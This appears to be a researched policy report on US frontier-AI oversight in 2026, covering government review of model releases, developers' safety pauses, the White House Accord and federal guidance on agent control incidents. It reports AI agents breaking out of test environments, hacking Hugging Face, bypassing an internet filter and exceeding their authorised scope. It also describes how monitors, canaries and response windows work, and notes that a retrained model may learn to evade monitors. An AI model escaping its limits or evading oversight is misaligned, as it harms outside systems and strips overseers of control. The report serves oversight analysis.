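The company wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. GPT-5.6 has classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing it. If they detect a possible violation, they can pause the answer until a larger model has reviewed the conversation. These checks sometimes interrupt harmless security work, and a preview with 20 companies doing ordinary tasks can reveal much about that problem. It is a poor test of resistance to attack, however, because trusted customers have little reason to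 attack the system.

For that, OpenAI relied on outside experts, who kept working during the preview, and on automated searches for universal bypasses. The searches had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

OpenAI's system card for the release lists evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. The public does not know which tests US officials ran, because the government's testing centre, CAISI, had reportedly stopped publishing assessments. It is also not publicly known what persuaded US officials by 8 July that a wider release was acceptable.

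The go-ahead is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.6 was safe. Sol later refused only 59% of the trick requests in OpenAI's comparison with Astra. That test may have been harder than any available in July, so the result does not prove that officials were careless. But nobody outside the process can compare the result with the standard officials applied.

The delay may also have harmed security. In its release documents, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this advantage for defenders might shrink as models improve. If so, 13 days of restricted access kept a useful tool from most defenders. The harm was smaller if the 20 partners included the companies whose software most needed repair.

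### A framework only its participants can read

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say when companies would start using it.

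Companies travelled to Washington the next day to go over the text. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies among those present. Forlini described the text as a draft and could not establish whether it was final, although the White House had just called it finished.

The White House does not plan to publish the framework, three sources told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Axios expected the document to detail the order's conditions for government access, including rules on insider threats and nondisclosure. The participants also discussed open-source models, but Axios's sources would not elaborate.

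Staged release is difficult for open models. OpenAI could limit GPT-5.6 to 20 customers because the model ran on servers it controlled or had approved. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and access can't be restricted again. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that litigates over the use of executive power, describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If so, officials may have postponed the harder problem of open models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

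The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

The administration has not explained why it is keeping the framework secret. The order requires officials to classify the process for measuring cyber abilities, but it neither requires nor forbids publication of the rest. Forlini suggests the reason could be national security or a wish to avoid comments from outside experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can’t have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

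There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, partly because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which kinds of attack worry the NSA. But publishing a deadline for the government's answer, or a list of qualifications for trusted partners, would reveal no vulnerability. Officials have already discussed the framework with staff from many companies, so it seems unlikely that all of it is too sensitive to publish.

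*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework, and that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. In August, Congress began asking why the testing centre had stopped publishing its reports. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report to it informally. América TeVé's Spanish version of the story, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it money and attention.

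On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority. It sued the agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction. It argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

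The government soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, the science office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. Protect Democracy's lawyer expected to agree on a schedule for further releases. By early December, the framework itself had not leaked or been officially published.

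### Does this amount to licensing?

The most direct case for calling the system de facto licensing comes from Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at a liberal think tank. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that no single government action created a licensing regime but argues that together they amount to one. His argument has four main premises:

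1. The government sets the standards that a powerful model must meet.
2. Officials decide who gets the model early and when the public can have it.
3. A developer that refuses to cooperate can expect punishment.
4. Congress has not explicitly authorised any of this.

The premise about standards is the least certain. Under the order, the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to be a covered frontier model. The order sets no safety standard that the model must then meet, and outsiders do not know whether the framework does. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 without publishing any criteria. Their discretion may be more troubling than an ordinary licensing rule, because a company cannot tell in advance what will satisfy them.

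GPT-5.6 is good evidence that officials can control access and timing, though it is only one launch. OpenAI wanted an open launch, but the government reportedly approved customers one by one, and OpenAI released the model publicly a day after getting approval. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, according to Forlini, but giving early access is different from needing permission.

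Conner cites Fable 5 as an example of the threat of punishment. The example does not quite fit his argument, because Lutnick acted over a reported bypass, not a failure to seek approval. Still, the episode showed every other developer that an informal request could become a binding order within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce's export-control chief, made much the same point to Congress in July, which is strong evidence that officials see the export power as a reason for companies to cooperate.

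Conner is also right that no statute expressly creates a system for approving AI models. The GPT-5.6 request did not need one, since OpenAI was free to refuse. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay published soon after the president signed the order, argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no plausible statutory basis. A developer could probably win a case against a general licensing rule. But few companies would start a long lawsuit against a powerful regulator to avoid a two-week delay, so the practice could continue for years without a judge ruling on it.

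The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June without violating it. But the disclaimer does not limit Commerce's powers under export law, which the department had already used on Anthropic.

They can also point out that the government has not publicly refused any model permanently. It lifted the Fable 5 requirement after 18 days and cleared GPT-5.6 in 13. If every review ends this way, the burden is fairly light. But a refusal might never become public, because an official could tell a developer that its model was not ready and the developer could announce a later launch date.

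Developers may also cooperate out of self-interest. The Just Security essay describes the order as a way to control a "chokepoint", a place in a network that others must pass through to get goods, money or information. Whoever controls it can reward friends and keep competitors out. On this account, the leading developers take part because the government's approval makes them look responsible and helps protect their position. The order defines neither "trusted partner" nor the length of early access, so a developer and the government could in theory restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

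GPT-5.6's release does not fit that prediction well. OpenAI objected to the restricted stage, which ended in under two weeks, and a company hoping to keep its best model off the open market would be unlikely to apologise for doing so. OpenAI does support mandatory testing, and the essay quotes an OpenAI executive saying that no laboratory should decide alone. But a company can sensibly want one public rule for all its competitors and still dislike an improvised list of customers for its own launch.

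Free-market critics have reason to worry about companies that were not part of the discussions. Stan reports that a coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and in her headline she calls the secrecy an advantage for incumbents. A large developer that has read the rules can plan a review into its launch, while a start-up might learn about them only when its model is finished and investors are waiting. The law firm A&O Shearman, which the Just Security essay cites, has already advised companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners, which is much easier for companies with an office in Washington.

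Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned that companies may use safety arguments to obtain rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He was talking about new regulations, but an informal review can have the same effect.

Critics who agree that the rules should be public can still disagree about whether the government should have the power to restrict models. A free-market critic would normally want the government to give it up. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with safeguards against abuse, and concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He mainly fears favouritism, and gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an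 election but withholding it from the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the present arrangement.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch, since OpenAI waited for approval it did not legally need and had good reason to fear going ahead without it. It is less clear whether the term describes a lasting system. The most informative test would be for a developer to release a model as capable as Mythos without consulting anyone in government, because Commerce would then have to either act or allow the release.

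### When a request becomes coercion

US law lets officials try to persuade private companies but restricts their use of threats. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban a book, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the listed books. The court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship, although the state described the notices as advice.

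*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an official with far more direct power, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association claimed that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not threaten adverse action to punish or suppress its speech. Judges look at the whole context, and the court discussed four factors that can help them.

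| Factor | What is known about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Wording and tone | OpenAI calls it a request, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company describes its situation as voluntary. The exact words are not public. |
| Power over the company | The two White House offices had none of their own. Lutnick, who joined the discussions, could impose an export licence. |
| How the company understood it | Altman disliked the restriction but thought that accepting it was the best path to a wide release. |
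| Mention of consequences | None is publicly known, but the Fable 5 order was two weeks old and still in force. |

Lutnick's power and the timing support a finding of coercion, but what is known of his wording does not. A judge would want to know what he told Altman on 24 June. An explicit warning about export controls would greatly strengthen the case for coercion. If Lutnick only asked whether agencies had finished their tests, the government could plausibly call the exchange persuasion.

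A harder problem is that both Supreme Court cases concerned speech that officials disliked, while the administration asked OpenAI to wait because the model was good at hacking. It is also unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects software source code, but OpenAI sells access to GPT-5.6 without publishing its code. The Supreme Court cases would fit much better if officials made approval depend on how a model answered political questions, which Conner fears they could do in secret.

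Without a speech claim, OpenAI could argue that officials had exceeded their powers, but courts normally review only final agency decisions with legal consequences, and a request has none. OpenAI's customers would also have difficulty suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure was likely to harm them in the future. OpenAI's customers could more easily prove that the government's request caused the restriction, since the company announced this, but the restriction ended long before a court could have decided their case.

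### Proposals for a public process

Conner wants Congress to hold hearings on the Fable 5 order and the GPT-5.6 rollout, and then pass a law on frontier models. He argues that if the law lets the president temporarily restrict a model, it should also require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps let Congress overturn the decision. He would apply these protections to open models too.

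He describes two bills introduced by August, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Neither has yet given developers a legal process to rely on. Baker Botts reported on 30 October that the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, so a bill would probably become law only if the White House changed its position or Congress had enough votes to override a veto.

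The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a narrower change that agencies could largely make themselves. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. She suggests that the Pentagon name federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with classified work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

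Liu also wants NIST, the federal standards body, to publish the qualifications for trusted partners, which would be based on what an organisation does. An operator of hospital networks could then check whether it was eligible and complain if officials rejected it without good reason. This would reduce favouritism without revealing any test.

The assessors would be independent of the developers, because the centres' operating agreements restrict outside work, but less independent of the government, which pays them. Their dependence on the government matters for a company like Anthropic, which is still in court against the Pentagon, the department that would choose the assessors. Another body could choose them instead, or a developer could have the right to request a second assessment.

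Conner's approach would give a developer a way to appeal an order like the one against Fable 5, while Liu's would make the initial assessment more reliable and the choice of partners easier to check. Neither clearly covers a private request like the one OpenAI received. Conner wants disclosure and court review of any restriction "regardless of the authority used", but officials who only ask for a delay can claim that they used no authority. A law that covered only formal orders would give them another reason to keep asking informally. To prevent this, Congress could require agencies to record every request to delay or limit a model and to publish it within a fixed time, with any sensitive technical details removed.

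## July–December 2026: Developers' own pauses and the White House Accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached beyond the test environment. Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

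All three companies slowed or withheld some of their work in the following months, although President Trump publicly resisted calls for a slowdown. On 29 September, he and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits.

### OpenAI's pause in August

After the break-in, OpenAI suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company then introduced a more restricted way to run code and assessed individual tasks before letting them resume (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

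On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it described these measures in September.

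The Preparedness Framework partly explains this. It commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also linked the pause to the framework and called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had already found Astra to be Critical, but OpenAI wrote that day only that the model "may meet" the threshold, so on a strict reading of the framework the duty to halt had not begun.

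The framework also cannot explain why OpenAI restricted other models, or why it began doing so before the Astra results. The break-in better explains those steps. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

There is little sign that the government asked for the pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. About a week earlier, Trump had told reporters that his administration was "looking at controls" but did not want to restrict companies and come second to China. Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting lawmakers in Washington the same day. Altman rejected the word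 "deceleration" but said the industry needed to "pace" development as models became more capable. Even without a request, OpenAI may have feared that a second break-in would bring a much harsher response from Congress or the Commerce Department.

During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. Classifiers inspect text as the model produces it and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert indicates that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. An agent, which works much faster than a person, could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system first detected a problem.

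It also became harder to tell who at OpenAI was responsible for the tests that trigger its framework. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied this and said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation. Specialists may test their own fields better, but a central team can more easily apply one standard across all of them.

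### Astra's release and the federal review

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra with some functions limited on 3 September, two days after it rated the model Critical. At the same time, it claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models and meaningfully approximated "artificial general intelligence", according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

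The Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misuse before this release. It did not specify which cyber functions OpenAI should block or who should get them first, so management chose the restrictions.

Federal officials reviewed Astra before its release. Altman confirmed this around the time of a G20 meeting on innovation, where he spoke alongside Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He called the voluntary review productive, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying of it, "But we of course did it." His "of course" suggests that OpenAI no longer saw declining as a serious option, although he may have meant only that a responsible developer would take part.

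The White House had confirmed on 3 August, exactly a month before Astra's rollout, that its review framework was complete. A review lasting the full 30 days could have fitted into that month. OpenAI was already holding Astra back to build its own safeguards, so the review may not have delayed the model. The framework remained secret, and Altman's account does not show what officials tested or whether they asked for changes.

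There is less evidence that officials reviewed Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the company announced on 30 September with restricted initial access. The restriction does not establish that they did, since a developer can limit access on its own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

### The second pause and the withheld model

OpenAI stopped more of its work in late September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, so the length of the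 pause depended on its own judgement.

OpenAI had already published its requirements for a Critical model on 1 September, and the Preparedness Framework does not explicitly require it to stop if safeguards fail later. By stopping, OpenAI seems to have done more than it had promised in writing.

Days later, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). An agent stays within its scope if it uses only the systems and permissions it needs for its task. For example, an agent asked to repair a website would go outside its scope if it found a password for the payroll system and used it to log in, even if it did so to finish the repair.

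CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the decision as OpenAI's own. OpenAI made it a day before its annual developer conference, giving up a visible commercial opportunity to launch the model there. This is some of the best evidence that a developer's internal standard can stop a product without government intervention. But OpenAI did not publish the pass mark or the model's score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly.

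Several headlines called the model scrapped or pulled. However, OpenAI's November statement that it was holding the model back leaves a later release open.

Jain said OpenAI wanted both its internal work and its releases to be safe, but that it had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (quoted in RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, 2026). A higher standard for release makes sense because millions of people may use a public model. But it does little about the danger that appeared in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and a model that exceeds its permissions can do damage before any customer receives it.

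### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. Its RSP did not require either step, because none of its thresholds concerns cyberattacks and its general commitment to consider pausing leaves the decision to Anthropic.

Stopping outside evaluations also created a safety risk, because these tests can uncover dangerous abilities before release. But a badly isolated test can itself cause an attack, and Anthropic's four incidents all began in evaluation environments. Halting the tests temporarily to repair the isolation was reasonable, provided that Anthropic did not release more capable models untested in the meantime.

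Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns. At the same time, he suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. The two positions are consistent, since a company can delay one faulty product without thinking that everyone else should wait, but this makes Meta's delay weak evidence that it supports common limits.

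| Decision | Did the company's framework require it? | What part did the government play? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Partly; the halt applies to Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet confirmed that rating | OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily |
| Restrictions on Astra | Safeguards were compulsory, but OpenAI chose which functions to limit | Officials reviewed the model before release |
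| OpenAI's late September pause | Not clearly | OpenAI announced it as its own decision |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | OpenAI cited its release standard, whose details are not public | OpenAI announced it as its own decision |
| Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations and riskier training | No | Anthropic announced it as its own decision |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Unclear; Zuckerberg cited safety and security generally | Meta presented it as its own decision |

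These companies held back more often because of a recent incident or a failed internal test than because a numbered threshold required it. That flexibility helped, since none of the frameworks covered the July incidents in detail. It also means the same managers could decide differently next time without breaking a rule.

### Amodei's proposal and the embedded evaluators

OpenAI initially acted alone when it paused in August, and its competitors were free to continue. Altman wrote in the announcement that the whole industry needed to coordinate on "shared safety standards".

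In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, developers agree on the speed of progress, and countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, endorsed the essay without making a commitment, writing that "Dario is right".

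An evaluator inside a company can see things that a visiting tester misses. A tester who gets a finished model for two weeks may find out whether it can write an exploit. An inside evaluator could also see whether the model had escaped a training environment a month earlier and whether management had ignored a warning. But someone who depends on the company for access, and perhaps for pay, may hesitate to embarrass it. The pledge's usefulness therefore depends on who selects the evaluators, what they may publish and whether the company can remove them.

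Coordinating on speed is legally harder. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint decision by developers to delay their best models might count as such an agreement. The government's approval would not necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and informal acceptance of a price-fixing scheme did not make it lawful. Agreeing on a common safety test is much less risky than agreeing on a release date, though a strict enough test could also delay releases.

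Seventeen days after the essay, the Accord took up part of Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators and included no agreement to slow down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What the six companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, were not among the six signatories.

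The document is two pages long, including the signatures. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
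2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices.

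The design closely resembles the system of financial controls at American public companies. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their own financial controls, an outside firm to audit those controls at larger companies, and an independent board committee to supervise the auditor. The system also works in large part because auditors use common standards, a separate body inspects the auditors, investors can read the results, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

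The Accord so far has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. None of its four layers requires a company to publish an audit or send it to an official, so a developer could show a damning report to its board committee and keep it from everyone else.

The Accord also lacks a capability threshold and a promise to withhold a model, both of which the Seoul commitments of 2024 called for. It requires signatories to fix problems, which might mean delaying a release, but it does not specify how serious a problem must be.

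The Accord goes further than the White House commitments of 2023 in two respects. Those commitments were mostly about models that companies intended to release, and outsiders could seldom verify that companies had kept them. The Accord also covers training, where several of the recent incidents occurred, and it assigns particular people to check the controls, so someone with access would at least know if a company broke its commitments.

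Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The president's signature does not make the Accord an order, and no agency can fine a company merely for ignoring it. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the four layers into law, and said they would apply the layers whether or not that happened.

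Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The order gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition. It puts no duty on developers, but it explains why the government's next document about AI agents calls them "SI agents".

### Ten practices for agents that escape their limits

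On 16 October, the standards body NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on the problem behind the July incidents. National Law Review calls it the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on reducing the risks of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks.

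The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas it may be the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The actions need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. A "near miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

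Whether an incident counts as a control incident depends partly on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed". For example, a developer might tell an agent to raise its score on a programming test, and the agent might find a badly configured server, reach the internet and break into another company's database to look for the answers. That would be a control incident, because nobody told the agent to break in. If the agent had instead attacked the database because it read an instruction that a criminal had hidden on a web page, the guidance would treat the attack as instructed. The damage could be identical, but the first case suggests a problem with the agent's own behaviour, while the second suggests a weakness that an outsider exploited.

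The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to disclosure:

1. Build technical limits. Agents should get only the access they need, work on machines that the developer discards afterwards and connect only to approved addresses. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these limits.
2. Prepare the organisation. This includes drills, a scale for rating severity, a channel for outside reports, independent auditors and a risk assessment before work starts.
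3. Watch for unexpected activity. Developers define what each agent may do and monitor the model, its software, the host machine and the network. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not.
4. Protect the monitors. Agents must not be able to alter logs, and developers should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. Even the text a monitor reads may contain an attack on it.
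5. Preserve evidence. The developer keeps the model's weights, logs and reasoning, as well as actions that the system blocked. People check the main facts, with help from models of a different family.
6. Stop the activity. Systems should automatically shut down the affected agent and pause similar ones, and staff should cancel any passwords it obtained and remove hidden ways back in.
7. Verify containment before resuming. The developer rebuilds from trusted copies, checks every safeguard and tests whether the new controls would have caught the original incident.
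8. Tell the affected parties, including those whose systems the agent merely passed through.
9. Notify the government. Developers first make any reports the law requires and can then share more with NIST's testing centre and the NSA.
10. Share information with the public when appropriate.

The seventh practice includes a warning about retraining. If a developer punishes a model whenever a monitor catches it escaping, the model may learn to avoid the monitor while still trying to escape. The agencies therefore advise developers to design a recovery that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

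Several practices in the guidance resemble what OpenAI had done in August, when it isolated code more strictly, reviewed individual tasks and waited for new requirements before restarting a large run. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance drew on NIST's existing rules for cyber incidents, the testing centre's own experience, and feedback from a working group in NIST's AI consortium. The agencies seem to have built on emerging practice, which makes the guidance realistic but less likely to require anything developers would find very difficult.

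The practices leave the most important decision with the developer. Training should start or resume only when leadership "is satisfied with the risk", but the guidance sets no maximum level of risk, so the standard depends on how cautious the company's executives are. The duty to document the accepted risk could still matter later, because it would give an investigator a record of who approved the restart and on what evidence.

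The guidance also covers many more incidents than California's SB 53. When an incident causes no death, injury or wider catastrophe, SB 53 requires a report only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a company's database and injured nobody could fall outside that definition but would plainly be a control incident. However, the federal guidance makes extra reporting to NIST and the NSA optional, so a company can stay silent about the incidents that would embarrass it most unless another law requires a report.

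The guidance might acquire some legal effect through private lawsuits. If an agent damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital could argue that the developer was negligent for ignoring precautions that three federal agencies had recommended. National Law Review expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether an AI company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to influence contracts and insurance. It also warns companies to settle conflicts with their privacy rules in advance, because the guidance recommends preserving large amounts of data that they might otherwise delete.

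### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and announced dates for putting the Accord into practice. CNA (2026) lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which had become part of SpaceX.

By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also made a weaker commitment to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

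A company may have to hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, though the auditor can use that month to learn how the company works. The greater problem is that the standards are "internal", so if each company writes its own, a company with lax standards can pass its audit easily while a stricter one fails. The regular meetings the companies agreed to in September could produce a common minimum, and the October practices would be an obvious starting point.

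Most of these steps overlap with promises or duties that already existed.

| The Accord and its deadline | OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks | State law |
|---|---|---|
| Process for controls announced by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January | OpenAI requires safeguards from the High level upwards; Anthropic reports on its models' behaviour and monitoring | California requires large developers to write and follow a framework, but lets them choose the safeguards |
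| Internal team by 31 December | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence; Anthropic has an officer responsible for its policy | California requires the framework to describe how the company ensures that it follows its own procedures |
| External auditor by 31 December | Anthropic commissions a roughly annual review of procedure; OpenAI may use outside evaluators | No regular audit in California or New York; Illinois provides for annual audits from 2028 |
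| Independent board committee to meet by 31 January | A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions; Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust approve certain reports | California and New York do not require such a committee |

The Accord's most substantial addition is an external auditor, since Illinois will not require one until 2028 and OpenAI's framework makes outside evaluation optional. For Anthropic, the change is smaller but still useful, because its existing review checks whether the company followed its procedures, and the Accord's auditor must also assess whether the controls work.

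A control can work as intended and still be too weak. OpenAI's alarm, for example, may allow an agent up to an hour before staff stop it. An auditor could confirm that every alert arrived on time and that staff stopped all unexplained activity within the hour, and the company would pass even if an agent had copied sensitive data in the first ten minutes. To judge whether an hour is acceptable, the auditor would need a standard for how much damage the company may risk, and the Accord does not set one.

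The White House's statement describes the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than checking controls. If the companies adopt that reading, their auditors would be more like the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed, but a brief press statement is weak evidence that the companies will do so.

The Accord may add more for signatories that state law covers less fully. California's main duties depend on training a very large model as well as on revenue, so Nvidia's revenue, which comes mostly from chips, would not be enough to bring it under them. By signing the Accord, Nvidia promised the same controls as the other five signatories for any frontier model it trains and deploys.

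At the December meeting, officials and companies also discussed cryptography, which protects bank payments and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This reassurance included no request for any developer to withhold a model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September, the day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can take them to court for deceiving customers. By contrast, companies can ignore the Accord and the October practices without breaking a law.

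In an investigation, the FTC could compare what a developer told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers were writing at the time. An investigation does not show that a company has done anything wrong, and it gives the agency no general power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

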